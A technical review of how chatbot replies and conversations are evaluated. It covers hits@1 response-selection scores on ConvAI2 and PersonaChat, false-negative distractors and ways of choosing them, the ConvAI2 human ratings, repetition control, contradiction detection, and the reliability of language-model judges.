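When the lab experts could name two candidates instead of one, their score on films rose from 69.7% to 94.0%, so the recorded reply was their second choice on about a quarter of the questions. This suggests they could usually rule out three candidates but had trouble choosing between the last two, perhaps because some distractors were also acceptable replies.

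### The best ConvAI2 results and the room left

The highest hits@1 scores on ConvAI2 and PersonaChat are now around 90%. *P5* (2023), which adds persona sentences to the context as a prompt, reports 90.5% on the original PersonaChat test set. In *MoCoRP*, Lee, Choi and Lee (2025) trained a model to predict how each persona sentence relates to the reply and got 90.7%. Judging by the older results listed beside it, this figure is for the ConvAI2 validation set.

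| Source | Data | Hits@1/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues, 2019 | ConvAI2 hidden test set | 80.7% |
| Humeau and colleagues, 2019 | ConvAI2 hidden test set | 87.9% |
| *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, 2020 | ConvAI2 validation set | 90.0% |
| *P5*, 2023 | Original PersonaChat test set | 90.5% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | ConvAI2 validation set | 90.7% |

Progress since 2019 may be smaller than it appears in the table, because strong models tend to do better on the validation set than on the hidden set. TransferTransfo fell from 82.1% to 80.7%, and a cross-encoder based on Google's language model BERT fell from 87.3% to 84.8%. Two of the competition's baselines scored about the same on both sets, so the drop may come from researchers choosing their models' settings on the validation set rather than from harder hidden items. If the 2025 model dropped by a similar amount,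 it would get between 88% and 89% on the hidden set, about the same as the best result from 2019.

The MoCoRP paper also tests ordinary BART without the persona training, which scored 90.45%, against 90.68% for the full method. The difference is about 18 of the 7,801 validation items, and each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The paper also applies its method to three larger language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, but does not report hits@1 for them. The top published scores therefore come from models that are small by current standards.

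A model with 90.7% hits@1 still gets about 730 validation items wrong. Some of these are probably impossible to get right except by luck, because the recorded reply is vague or a distractor fits equally well. To estimate how many, researchers could have people rank the same 20 candidates. The scores in the 2016 study can't provide this estimate because they come from other kinds of conversation and from lists of five candidates.

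Scores are lower, leaving more room for improvement, when the persona is less helpful. The *P5* model that scored 90.5% with the original personas scored 86.6% with the reworded ones, and a model of the same size that never saw personas scored 78.0%. Accuracy drops further when the persona is removed from a model that trained with it. *Viola* reports that a poly-encoder's accuracy fell from over 89% to 66.5% on the same validation set without the personas.

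## Choosing the distractors

A hits@1 score depends on the wrong replies in the list as well as on the model. Most researchers draw these distractors at random, so some are too easy to reject and others are acceptable replies. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2020) give an example of each in *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection*. If the context is "Do you have a car?", a model can easily reject "I play tennis." because it contains no words related to cars. "I don't know." would be a reasonable answer, but the test counts it as wrong.

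Off-topic distractors make the test too easy, because a model can reject them by comparing words without following the conversation. Distractors that are themselves acceptable replies, called false negatives, make some items partly a matter of luck. Lowe and colleagues raised the possibility of false negatives in their 2016 study of people taking the test, and noted that researchers can make the test harder by deliberately choosing confusing distractors.

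### How false negatives limit the score

Suppose that k of the 19 distractors are as good as the recorded reply, so that nothing in the context favours one of them over another. Even a perfect model can only guess among these k + 1 candidates, and it will be right 1/(k + 1) of the time. If each distractor independently has a probability f of being this good, averaging over the possible values of k gives

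best expected hits@1/20 = (1 − (1 − f)^20) / (20f)

For a list of another length, that length replaces 20 in both places.

| Share of distractors as good as the recorded reply | 4 candidates | 20 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 91% | 63% |
| 2% | 97% | 83% | 43% |
| 5% | 93% | 64% | 20% |

Two studies measured how many random distractors are acceptable, both using DailyDialog. In *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham, 2021), three annotators checked 500 random distractors and found five acceptable, or 1%. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020), annotators also checked 500 and confirmed that 95% were irrelevant, which leaves about 5%, even though the team had avoided short replies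 that might fit anywhere.

If 5% of distractors were also acceptable replies in PersonaChat, and this rate were the same for every item, no model could be expected to score above 64% on ConvAI2. The best models score about 90%, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. One likely reason is that false negatives cluster in certain contexts. Many random replies are acceptable after an opening "hi", but almost none are after a question about bow hunting. Suppose half the distractors are acceptable in one context in ten, and none are in the rest. The average is still 5%, but the highest expected score rises to 91% because the false negatives affect only a tenth of the items.

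Another reason is that an acceptable reply may be less likely than the recorded one. "I don't know" fits many contexts, but a model can reasonably assign a higher probability to a reply that mentions the hobby the partner has just asked about. The formula should therefore use the share of distractors that are as good as the recorded reply, which may be well below the share that annotators accept.

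### Two stress tests from ConvAI2

Dinan and colleagues ran two extra tests on the leading ConvAI2 entrants that could rank candidates, to find out how much they relied on matching words.

In one test, the organisers replaced the personas with the reworded versions, which share few or no words with the originals. Their retrieval baseline did much worse with these personas. Hugging Face scored best, followed closely by a team called Little Baby. A large drop in score suggests that a model was finding the recorded reply by matching words from the persona, although, as in the original PersonaChat experiments, some of the drop may be due to facts changed in the rewording.

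In the other test, the organisers added the partner's last message to the list of candidates. People almost never reply by repeating the message they just received, so this candidate should be easy to reject. Most models' scores fell, and even Hugging Face's, the most resistant, fell somewhat. A real reply often shares a few words with the message before it, and the models had evidently learned to give high scores to this overlap without learning that a complete copy is wrong.

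This result is easier to interpret because the context and the other 20 candidates stay the same. If a model scores each candidate separately, adding the partner's message can't change the order of the others. The fall in hits@1 then equals the share of items on which that message scored higher than a recorded reply that had ranked first.

Later papers ran a similar test on PersonaChat, adding a random line from the context instead of the last message. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham trained a ranking model based on BERT with random distractors. It scored 91.4% on lists of ten candidates with only random distractors, and 82.0% when a line from the context replaced one of them. (Their table labels these figures as mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the recorded reply's position. That average can't be lower than hits@1, so the two column headings must be swapped.)

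Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) found a far larger drop in *PNEG*. A model trained in much the same way fell from 81.5% with random distractors to 31.6% when the list included a line from the context. They used half as many training contexts, which may explain part of the difference. They also trained a model on distractors written by GPT-3, a large language model, and it scored 77.4% and 68.4% on the same two tests. An ordinary hits@1 leaderboard would put this model four points behind the first, although it was more than twice as accurate when the list contained a copied line.

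### Distractors that share words with the recorded reply

Sato and colleagues tried to fix both problems by collecting distractors similar to the recorded reply and then having people remove any that were also acceptable replies. They hoped to use the test to pick out promising generative models before paying for a human evaluation.

The researchers took the first four turns of DailyDialog conversations, using the first three as the context and the fourth as the recorded reply. For each recorded reply, they retrieved ten lines from a collection of film subtitles by matching words with a search engine and comparing sentence meanings. Five crowdworkers then rated how well each line fitted the context, from 1 to 5, or gave it 0 if it was ungrammatical. The researchers discarded a line if at least three workers gave it 3 or more, or at least three gave it 0. Crowdworkers rated the recorded replies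 in the same way, and the researchers dropped the question if at least three workers gave the reply 3 or less.

The finished test has 1,019 questions with four candidates each. In one question, a tourist asks a stranger to take a photo and shows them which button to press. The recorded reply is "Do I have to focus it?", and the distractors are "Could he not focus on that?", "But I do have ninja focus." and "Do not lose your focus!" All four candidates contain the word "focus", so that word doesn't help identify the recorded reply.

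The team ran TF-IDF, a word-matching program, on the test to check that the distractors made it harder for such programs. TF-IDF's accuracy was 0.461, compared with 0.671 when the team replaced the distractors with random lines. Guessing gives 0.25, so matching words still helps on the new test, but much less.

The similarity of the distractors may have created another shortcut. Sato and colleagues retrieved every distractor for its resemblance to the recorded reply, so that reply may be the candidate that most resembles the other three. A program could then pick it without seeing the context. They don't report a baseline that does this.

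### Whether the chosen distractors rank models better

The team then trained ten generative models of different architectures and sizes and ranked them in several ways. For the human ranking, each model wrote replies to 56 of the contexts, and five people rated every reply. For the ranking test, each model answered all 1,019 questions by choosing the candidate with the lowest loss. The table gives the rank correlation between each automatic ranking and the human one.

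| Ranking of the ten models | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with chosen distractors | 0.48 |
| Accuracy with random distractors, average of 100 draws | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.35 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.09 |
| METEOR | 0.07 |
| BLEU-1 | −0.36 |
| One group of human raters against the other | 0.87 |

Sato and colleagues conclude that their test agrees with human judgement better than the word-overlap measures do, but its correlation of 0.48 is not statistically significant (p = 0.19). With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. The experiment therefore can't establish that scores from the chosen distractors correlate with human judgement, or that they do so better than scores from random distractors, whose correlation was only 0.05 lower on average.

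With random distractors, the correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.06 to 0.67 across the 100 draws. The models, contexts and human ratings were the same each time, so all of this variation came from the choice of distractors. A new draw can easily change a model's accuracy on 1,019 questions by a percentage point, which is enough to reorder models of similar quality. A researcher who made only one draw could have concluded either that ranking tests are useless or that they work fairly well.

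We don't know whether the chosen distractors give a more stable ranking, since Sato and colleagues made only one set. Publishing a fixed set ensures that all models are tested on the same distractors, but it doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same with a different set.

A wrong choice on this test can help diagnose a model's weakness. In one question, a mother has told her child to stop playing computer games, and the child replies, "Mom, I'll be finished soon." A distractor reads, "You are to be finished very soon." A model that prefers the distractor may have trouble keeping track of who is speaking. The researchers tried to label the fault in 50 distractors and succeeded with 22. Nine of these had the wrong subject, eight contradicted the context, four gave too little information and one had the wrong tense.

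### Distractors written by people

Sai and colleagues had annotators write distractors from scratch for the DailyDialog++ dataset. The annotators used words from the context, or related words, in replies that made no sense there. Two other annotators then removed or rewrote any reply that was acceptable or borderline, and another person made a final check. The dataset has five such distractors for each of 11,429 contexts.

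In one conversation, a speaker says that push-ups are "a piece of cake" and claims to be able to do 30 in a minute. One distractor is "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" It repeats a phrase from the conversation and relates to exercise, but it doesn't answer the other speaker's disbelief.

The human-written distractors were much harder than random ones for a BERT-based model that the team had trained on 727 million examples from Reddit and then on DailyDialog++ with random distractors. The model labelled each reply as relevant or irrelevant. Half of the replies were relevant, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model's accuracy was 88.3% with random distractors and 66.8% with human-written ones.

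Replies written specifically as distractors can also share recognisable patterns. Those in DailyDialog++ average 13.8 words, against 10.1 for the relevant replies, so a program could do better than chance by preferring shorter replies. The training experiments suggest that some models learned cues like this. The table shows the accuracy of RUBER-Large, an older type of relevance model, after training on different distractors.

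| Distractors in training | Tested with random distractors | Tested with human-written distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| Human-written | 64.0% | 90.5% |
| Both | 79.9% | 86.5% |

After training only on human-written distractors, RUBER-Large did far worse on random distractors than on human-written ones, although random distractors should be easier for a model that has learned what makes a reply relevant. It had probably learned to recognise something about how the annotators wrote, or to reject replies that repeat words from the context, and neither would help it reject a random reply. A high score on one kind of hard distractor is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the model also does well on another kind.

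### Distractors written by machines

Writing five distractors by hand for every context is expensive, so several teams have tried to automate it. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham developed two methods, both using versions of GPT-2:

- **Mask-and-fill** blanks out parts of a suitable reply and fills them in as if the reply belonged to a different conversation. For a question about someone's hotel stay, it can turn a sensible answer into "I enjoyed a lot at the marriage".
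- **Keyword-guided generation** writes a reply for a different conversation but makes it include words from the right one. When the context is "How long did it take you to get your license?", it produces "We will bring our license and documents."

Lee, Park and colleagues gave GPT-3 two examples from DailyDialog++ and asked for five irrelevant replies containing keywords from a new conversation. This cost about three cents per context, roughly a tenth of the cost of using people. But a model trained to continue conversations well tends to write acceptable replies even when instructed to write bad ones. In one of their examples, a speaker asks how to prepare for an upcoming job interview, and GPT-3's supposedly irrelevant replies include "To be honest man, I don't know what to say," which a friend might well say.

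In *Challenging Instances are Worth Learning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid distractors that are actually good replies by scrambling the conversation before a language model replied to it. They swapped turns or replaced some with lines from elsewhere, generated several replies, and kept the one with the highest perplexity given the original conversation, reasoning that a surprising reply is less likely to be good. They used these replies to train ranking models, not to test them. On conversations between shoppers and customer service staff, a BERT model trained with them had a hits@1 of 66.1% with ten candidates, against 61.0% without them. Without the scrambling, hits@1 fell to 43.1%. The researchers attribute the fall to false negatives, which would have taught the model to reject good replies.

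Two of these papers had people count the acceptable replies among 500 distractors of each kind, all for DailyDialog++ contexts.

| Source of distractors | Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham | Lee, Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Mask-and-fill | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Keyword-guided generation | 0.8% | not tested |
| Random | 1.0% | not tested |
| Retrieved by similarity to the context | 2.0% | not tested |
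| GPT-3 | not tested | 4.2% |

The rates for human-written and mask-and-fill distractors are more than three times as high in the second study as in the first, probably because the second study's raters were more willing to accept a reply. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Within each study, the human-written distractors had the fewest false negatives, though several of the differences amount to only one or two replies.

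Retrieved distractors had twice as many false negatives as random ones. Searching for replies close to the context avoids off-topic distractors but finds more that are acceptable replies, so retrieval works best when people check the results, as in the test by Sato and colleagues. GPT-3's distractors need the same check. If 4.2% of the distractors were as good as the recorded reply, the Hits@1 ceiling with 20 candidates would be 69%, compared with 88% at the 1.4% rate for human-written ones.

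Researchers still use language models for this purpose. *DRE* (2025), a paper on scoring dialogue replies, used GPT-4 to write five acceptable and five misleading replies to each PersonaChat context, because the dataset has neither.

### Choosing distractors for a persona test

When the task is to identify the reply a particular person wrote, a good distractor can be a sensible reply. It counts as a false negative only if that person might have written it.

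In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind with 5,687 questions and four candidate replies per question. The model sees a person's earlier posts or messages, or a description of a fictional character, and must pick the reply the person or character gave. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) uses the same questions to evaluate models that imitate people.

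For the 2,000 questions based on social media, the distractors are other users' real replies to similar posts. This is a good way to keep them on topic without a distractor writer's habits giving them away. But Du and colleagues started with 8,045 questions and kept those with the largest gap between the similarity scores of the true reply and the closest distractor. This filter removes ambiguous questions, but it also favours questions that a simple similarity measure can answer. A baseline that picks the reply most similar to the person's earlier posts would show how many questions require more than similarity.

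The paper describes the distractors for another 2,500 questions, based on chat messages, first as real replies from similar conversations and later as replies written by GPT-5. If GPT-5 wrote them, a model could sometimes find the answer by picking the only reply that a person wrote, without using the person's history. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and it may be unusually good or bad at rejecting its own writing.

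### A working procedure

A researcher who wants a ranking test that other people can interpret and repeat could proceed as follows:

1. Draw several lists of distractors for each test item, perhaps ten, and publish the lists themselves.
2. Score every model on the same lists, and report the average hits@1 and the range across draws.
3. Have people check a random sample of the lists for acceptable distractors.
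4. Run a word-matching program and a program that ignores the context on the same lists.
5. Add the partner's last message to each list, and report how far each score falls.

Publishing the distractor lists matters because two papers could both use "19 random distractors", draw different ones, and rank the same models differently. Using several draws also makes comparisons between models more reliable. If one model leads by a point on average but is behind in four draws out of ten, its lead may depend on the choice of distractors.

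The human check can use the simple format from *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (2022), in which annotators see the context with all the candidates below it and tick every one that would be appropriate. The list should include the recorded reply without a label, because annotators who know which reply is recorded may judge the others more harshly. If annotators often leave the recorded reply unticked, the item is poor.

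Checking whole lists is better than checking single distractors. Finding five acceptable replies among 500 distractors gives a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. With 20 candidates, the corresponding ceilings are 97% and 81%, so the researcher can't tell whether a model at 90% has room to improve. Nor can the researcher tell from single distractors whether false negatives cluster. With whole lists, the researcher can count the acceptable distractors in each one, k, and average 1/(k + 1) over the sample. This estimate of the ceiling is cautious because some acceptable distractors will be less likely than the recorded reply.

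The ticks also allow a more lenient score that counts any acceptable candidate as correct. If a model's hits@1 is 85% on the checked lists but it chooses an acceptable reply 95% of the time, two thirds of its apparent errors are acceptable replies.

TF-IDF is good enough for the word-matching baseline, and its result belongs in the same table as the models' scores. On the questions by Sato and colleagues, an accuracy of 0.70 would be only three points above word matching with random distractors, but 24 points above it with the chosen ones. The program that ignores the context could choose the shortest candidate, or the one most similar to the others. If it does clearly better than chance, the distractors differ from the correct reply in a way that reveals the answer, and the researcher should replace them before testing any models.

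## Checking the scores against people's judgements of conversations

Hugging Face had the best perplexity, hits@1 and F1 of the 23 entrants in ConvAI2's automatic round, but it did not win the competition. The people who talked to the finalists preferred Lost in Conversation, a generative model that had picked the recorded reply on only 17.1% of items.

### The ConvAI2 ratings

Dinan and colleagues paired paid workers with each system for a chat of four to six turns, in which both sides played a persona. Afterwards the worker answered "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. The organisers adjusted the 100 ratings per system for how harshly or generously each worker scored, but this did not change the systems' ranking. One of the seven finalists chose not to take part.

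| System | Perplexity | Hits@1/20 | F1 | Engagingness (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1% | 17.77 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7% | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | – | 64.8% | – | 2.44 |
| Organisers' retrieval baseline | – | 55.2% | 11.9 | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 13.8% | 16.91 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | – | 16.01 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.39 | 1.60 |
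| People | – | – | – | 3.48 |

The organisers couldn't explain why Lost in Conversation had beaten Hugging Face, so they drew a random sample of both systems' conversations and rated them again without knowing which system was which. One annotator gave Lost in Conversation an average of 2.78 and Hugging Face 2.47, and the other gave them 2.71 and 2.00. The workers had given the same conversations 3.29 and 2.80. Both annotators scored the conversations lower than the workers had, but Lost in Conversation had the higher average in all three sets of ratings.

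Volunteers also chatted with the systems through Facebook Messenger and Telegram and rated them. Many of these chats were senseless or offensive. In one, the person typed little except "Bye" and gave the bot 5 out of 5. The organisers had no systematic way to separate the bad chats from the good ones, so they discarded all of the volunteers' ratings.

The paid workers also guessed which of two personas their chat partner had been playing. They were right 98% of the time for Hugging Face and 93% for ADAPT Centre, the least enjoyable system, compared with 96% for human partners. The organisers often saw models repeat their persona sentences almost word for word, which makes a persona easy to recognise but doesn't make the conversation enjoyable.

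### Too few systems to measure a correlation

It is tempting to turn the table into correlations. Ordered by perplexity, the four teams with both figures are Hugging Face, Happy Minions, Mohd Shadab Alam and ADAPT Centre. The ratings swap the middle two. If d is the difference between a team's two ranks and n is the number of teams, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8

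The last column below gives the probability of a correlation at least this high if the two orders were unrelated.

| Score | Teams with both figures | Rank correlation with engagingness | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 0.8 | 17% |
| Hits@1 | 4 | 0.4 | 38% |
| F1 | 5 | 0.2 | 39% |

None of these results is remarkable. Four teams can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even perfect agreement would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

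The three correlations also cover different teams, and the one for perplexity leaves out the winner, Lost in Conversation, which did not submit a perplexity. With it included, the correlation could have been anywhere from −0.1, if its perplexity was the worst of the five, to 0.9, if it was the best. The upper end is more likely, because the system was built on OpenAI's GPT and trained on a lot of extra conversation.

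Much of the 64-point gap in hits@1 may come from how the two systems scored candidates, a difference that matters little when a system writes its own replies. Hugging Face ranked candidates with an output trained for that purpose, and Lost in Conversation's 17.1% is close to what other generative models got without such an output.

ConvAI2 showed that a system can lead on all three scores and still lose to another by a clear margin when people judge the conversations. The scores may still be useful, and Dinan and colleagues say that they had too little data to measure the correlation in depth. The much stronger correlation for Meena came from versions of a single model, whereas the ConvAI2 entrants had little in common.

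### Faults that build up over several turns

Blind annotators often complained that Hugging Face's model asked too many questions. The organisers checked the logs and found that in its 100 conversations the model opened a reply with a word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, while people did so 12 times. They tentatively concluded that the questions had hurt its rating.

Most of the systems shared other faults. One model generated "i work as a snowboard instructor" and later "i work for a food company". Another generated "what do you do for a living?" after its partner had mentioned working on computers, and the partner replied "I just told you silly". Models also produced repetition that simple counts of repeated phrases missed, such as "i like watching horror" followed by "i love watching scary movies".

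A next-reply test misses these faults for slightly different reasons:

- **Repetition and self-contradiction** need an earlier reply by the model, and the test always supplies a human one instead.
- **Too many questions** is a fault of the whole conversation. Each question may be a reasonable next reply to the human transcript, and the test never adds them up.
- **Asking what the partner has already said** can happen in the test, since the partner's answer is in the context. But if the recorded reply is about something else, a foolish question and a sensible remark can both get an F1 of zero.

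Even a rating of a whole conversation misses some repetition. Only 86% of Lost in Conversation's replies were unique across its logs, compared with 97% for Hugging Face and 99% for people. Someone who chats with the system once for five turns is unlikely to notice the repetition, but a regular user might well tire of it.

### Controlling repetition, specificity and questions

The organisers could only look for patterns in finished conversations. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues changed one behaviour of a chatbot at a time and measured the effect. They started with an ordinary generative model trained on PersonaChat, with a perplexity of 26.83 on the validation set, and built 28 versions of it. More than 100 workers chatted with each version for six turns and rated it on the ConvAI2 engagingness scale and several others.

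To reduce repetition, the researchers changed the decoding but not the network. At each step, the program subtracted 3.5 from the log-probability of any word that would complete a two-word phrase from the bot's earlier replies, which divides the word's probability by about 33. It also banned the bot from reusing any content word. This rule is drastic, since a bot that has mentioned its dog can't say "dog" again, but it did no obvious harm over six turns.

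A similar adjustment made replies more specific by favouring rare words. For questions, the researchers retrained the network with an extra input that sets how often its replies should contain a question mark.

| Version | Replies with a question mark | Engagingness (1–4) | Seems human (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no controls | 81% | 2.35 | 1.81 |
| Repetition control | 50% | 2.89 | 2.50 |
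| Repetition control, rarer words | 46% | 2.99 | 2.49 |
| Repetition control, more questions | 66% | 3.07 | 2.42 |
| Repetition control, nearly all questions | 99.5% | 2.84 | 2.26 |
| People | 29% | 3.31 | 3.40 |

(The ratings are raw averages. The question rates come from replies to the validation data, and the 29% is the rate in PersonaChat's own conversations.)

Repetition control had by far the largest effect. It closed more than half of the gap in engagingness between the original bot and people. Ratings for avoiding repetition rose from 2.14 to 2.89 out of 3, and people scored 2.90. The first three versions in the table share one network, so their perplexity is the same (26.83) and can't be used to compare them.

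The evidence on questions is weaker, and it doesn't fit the ConvAI2 organisers' explanation very well. The highest rating went to a version that asked questions in two thirds of its replies, more than twice the human rate. Even when almost every reply was a question, only 11.9% of workers said that the bot asked too many. But with a standard deviation of about 0.9 and roughly 100 ratings per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 0.25. The rise from 2.89 to 3.07 and the fall to 2.84 are both within that margin. Perhaps Hugging Face's questions annoyed people because they changed the subject. Dinan and colleagues mention this possibility, but counting question words can't test it.

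The best version's raw enjoyment score of about 3.1 matched that of Lost in Conversation, which had about 12 times as much training data. The comparison isn't exact, because See and colleagues corrected the capitalization and spacing before workers saw the replies. When asked whether their partner was human, workers gave the best version 2.42, compared with 3.40 for real people.

### The case for keeping automatic scores

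Dinan and colleagues still defended automatic scores. They argue that an untrained model does badly on all three, and that training a model to improve any of them will also improve its human ratings. It is harder to use the scores to tell apart models that are already fairly similar. Researchers can use them to narrow down which models to test with people, and can optimise for them when no human is available.

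The organisers used the scores to choose finalists and nearly excluded the eventual winner, Lost in Conversation. They ranked each team by its best placing on any one score. Lost in Conversation was eighth on hits@1 and had no perplexity score, so it reached the final only because it was third on F1, the score on which a constant string of common words beat every team. Taking the top seven on hits@1 would have excluded it. Keeping any system that does well on at least one of several scores is therefore safer than relying on a single score or an average.

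The argument about training has better support. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to raise the log-probability of recorded replies in DailyDialog, which is the same as lowering perplexity. The average log-probability of held-out replies rose from −3.56 to −1.72. Two annotators then compared the model's reply with the recorded one for 100 contexts, without knowing which was which. The model's win rate rose from 36.5% before training to 47.25% after it, where 50% would mean that its replies were as good as the human ones. Another version wrote out reasoning before each reply and learned to keep the reasoning that made the recorded reply more probable. It reached an average log-probability of −1.24 and a win rate of 49.75%, but with 100 contexts the difference between the two trained versions' win rates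 is too small to show which was better. The study tested only single replies, so it doesn't show whether the model would repeat itself over a whole conversation.

### Detecting contradictions automatically

Dinan and colleagues hoped that a task called dialogue natural language inference would fill one of the gaps. In this task, a program classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. According to *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), the original dataset took its pairs from persona descriptions and dialogue turns. A researcher could let a chatbot talk to someone, compare each reply with its persona and earlier replies, and count the contradictions.

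Comparing pairs of sentences is enough to catch contradictions like the snowboard instructor who works for a food company, but many contradictions are less direct. *RankJudge* (2026), which plants faults in conversations to test automatic judges, describes one in which "primary factor" in an early turn becomes "one of several factors" later. The instructions for planting such faults call for different wording in the two turns, so that a reader has to work out what both imply.

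A detector also needs to see enough of the conversation. *VISTA* (2025) breaks replies into separate claims and checks each one. On dialogues in which a model contradicts itself, this method had an F1 of only 1.6 out of 100 with one language model when the checking step lacked the full conversation. This F1 combines the share of flagged turns that are real contradictions with the share of contradictions found, and unlike Token F1, it does not measure shared words. Adding the conversation raised the F1 of one strong model by 61.2 points. In *SKG-Eval* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 47.8 on a set of planted contradictions and similar faults, but the set has only six conversations, so this figure is very weak evidence.

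Researchers can test for contradictions with a fixed history if they write it to invite one. In an example from *MultiChallenge* (2025), an assistant explains how to set up an e-reader, telling the user to register the device after connecting it to Wi-Fi. Later the user says the device is connected and asks the assistant to confirm that all that's left is to choose a book. Most leading models of the time agreed, contradicting the earlier instructions. Of the benchmark's 273 conversations, 50 test for this kind of fault. PersonaChat items seldom reveal it because ordinary small talk contains few such invitations to contradict what was said earlier.

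A bot that answers "ok" to everything never contradicts itself, so a contradiction count needs to appear beside a rating of the conversation's quality.

### Asking people about whole conversations

Human ratings of complete conversations come closest to what chatbot developers want to know, but small studies can detect only large differences. If ConvAI2's ratings varied as much as those in See and colleagues' study, the margin of error on the difference between two systems was about 0.25. The winner's lead of 0.43 is well above that, but Hugging Face's lead of 0.24 over Little Baby is not. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 620 conversations per system.

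The result also depends on how workers are asked. On a scale from 1 to 4, workers rated the version with rarer words 3.00 for interestingness and the ordinary repetition-controlled version 2.96, no real difference. See and colleagues then showed other workers a conversation with each version and asked which speaker was more interesting. The version with rarer words won 75.5% of about 300 comparisons. The researchers suggest that workers using the scale may have been rating the task, a slightly dull getting-acquainted chat, more than the bot. Direct comparison removes that problem because both conversations come from the same task.

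### Language models as judges of single replies

A cheaper option is to ask a language model to rate the conversation. This method doesn't need a recorded reply, so a good reply doesn't score lower for differing from the transcript.

For single replies, scores from language-model judges match people's ratings better than word-overlap scores do. In *DRE*, three people rated 600 replies to PersonaChat contexts. The best overlap measure, BLEU-1, correlated with their ratings at 0.33. Judges using GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 with two published prompts correlated at 0.52 to 0.62. Some of the replies were deliberately misleading, which probably made good and bad replies easier to tell apart than they would be among ordinary chatbots' replies.

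The one-to-many problem remains, however. In a related test on DailyDialog++, GPT-4 correctly rejected 97.4% of the misleading replies but accepted only 80.4% of the suitable ones. It therefore rejected about one good reply in five, even without a recorded reply to compare them with.

Zhang and Traum compared two language models acting as judges, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, with the two people who had rated replies in 20 ConvAI2 conversations. The average correlation between a model and a person ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, compared with 0.44 between the two people. Twenty conversations are too few to establish that the models could replace the human raters.

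### Language models as judges of whole conversations

Results for whole conversations vary far more, partly because the studies measure very different things. In *MultiTalk* (2026), people and automatic judges scored 100 samples of spoken conversation from five speech models. *StoryMI* (2026) used machine-written therapy sessions. In *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), students talked to six chatbots for about 15 turns and rated them on ten qualities, and the organisers then ran a competition for automatic judges with fewer than 13 billion parameters. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, most of them about half an hour long. Models had to predict how successful the speakers felt their conversation had been.

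| Study | Judge | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| *MultiTalk* | Gemma-4-31B | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| *MultiTalk* | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 to 0.77 |
| *StoryMI*, depth and progress | Language-model judges | 0.33 and 0.36 |
| *StoryMI*, coherence, naturalness and empathy | Language-model judges | Below 0.10 |
| Mendonça and colleagues, overall quality | Llama-3-8B | 0.38 |
| Züfle and colleagues, from transcripts | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 |
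| Züfle and colleagues, from recordings | Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.32 |

Qwen3.5-27B's scores had a correlation with people's judgements of more than 0.7 in one study and 0.28 in the other. The most likely reason is that the two studies differed in how much quality varied. Five speech models may differ a great deal, whereas 92% of the strangers' conversations fell in the middle of three bands of success. When Züfle and colleagues compared only the top and bottom bands, Qwen3.5-27B scored the better conversation higher 90.3% of the time. Another possible reason is that the speakers knew how they had felt, which a transcript may not show. A judge's correlation in one study therefore may not hold in another.

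Length explains some of the success. Choosing the longer transcript was right for 83.2% of the pairs from the top and bottom bands, and for 61.3% of more typical pairs, on which no judge reached 70%. When the judges saw two conversations together, Phi-4 and an older Qwen model picked the first one about 90% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders reveals this bias, but it doesn't help to rank the conversations if the judge has no preference between them.

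The team also collected 200 phone-style conversations in which a caller booked or changed a flight with a person or one of four AI systems. Individual raters agreed with the others on which agent had done the task better 84.2% of the time. Always choosing the shorter conversation was right 65.0% of the time, and no judge did better than that. The longer conversation was usually better in small talk but worse in these calls, so a judge that has learned to favour longer or shorter conversations from one kind will fail on the other.

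The organisers' own baseline, a plain prompt to Llama-3-8B, won the competition run by Mendonça and colleagues with an average correlation of 0.168 over the ten qualities. This overstates the agreement with the students' ratings, because the average ignores minus signs and the baseline's ratings of trust and skill correlated slightly negatively with the students'. With the signs restored, the average is 0.12.

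Poor human ratings may account for part of this. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* that, in the competition they entered, several rating scales ran from 0 to 100 in the development data but from 1 to 10 in the test data. Their trained model for relevance had a correlation of 0.79 on the validation data and −0.10 on the test data. Each development conversation also had only one rater, so agreement between raters cannot be measured.

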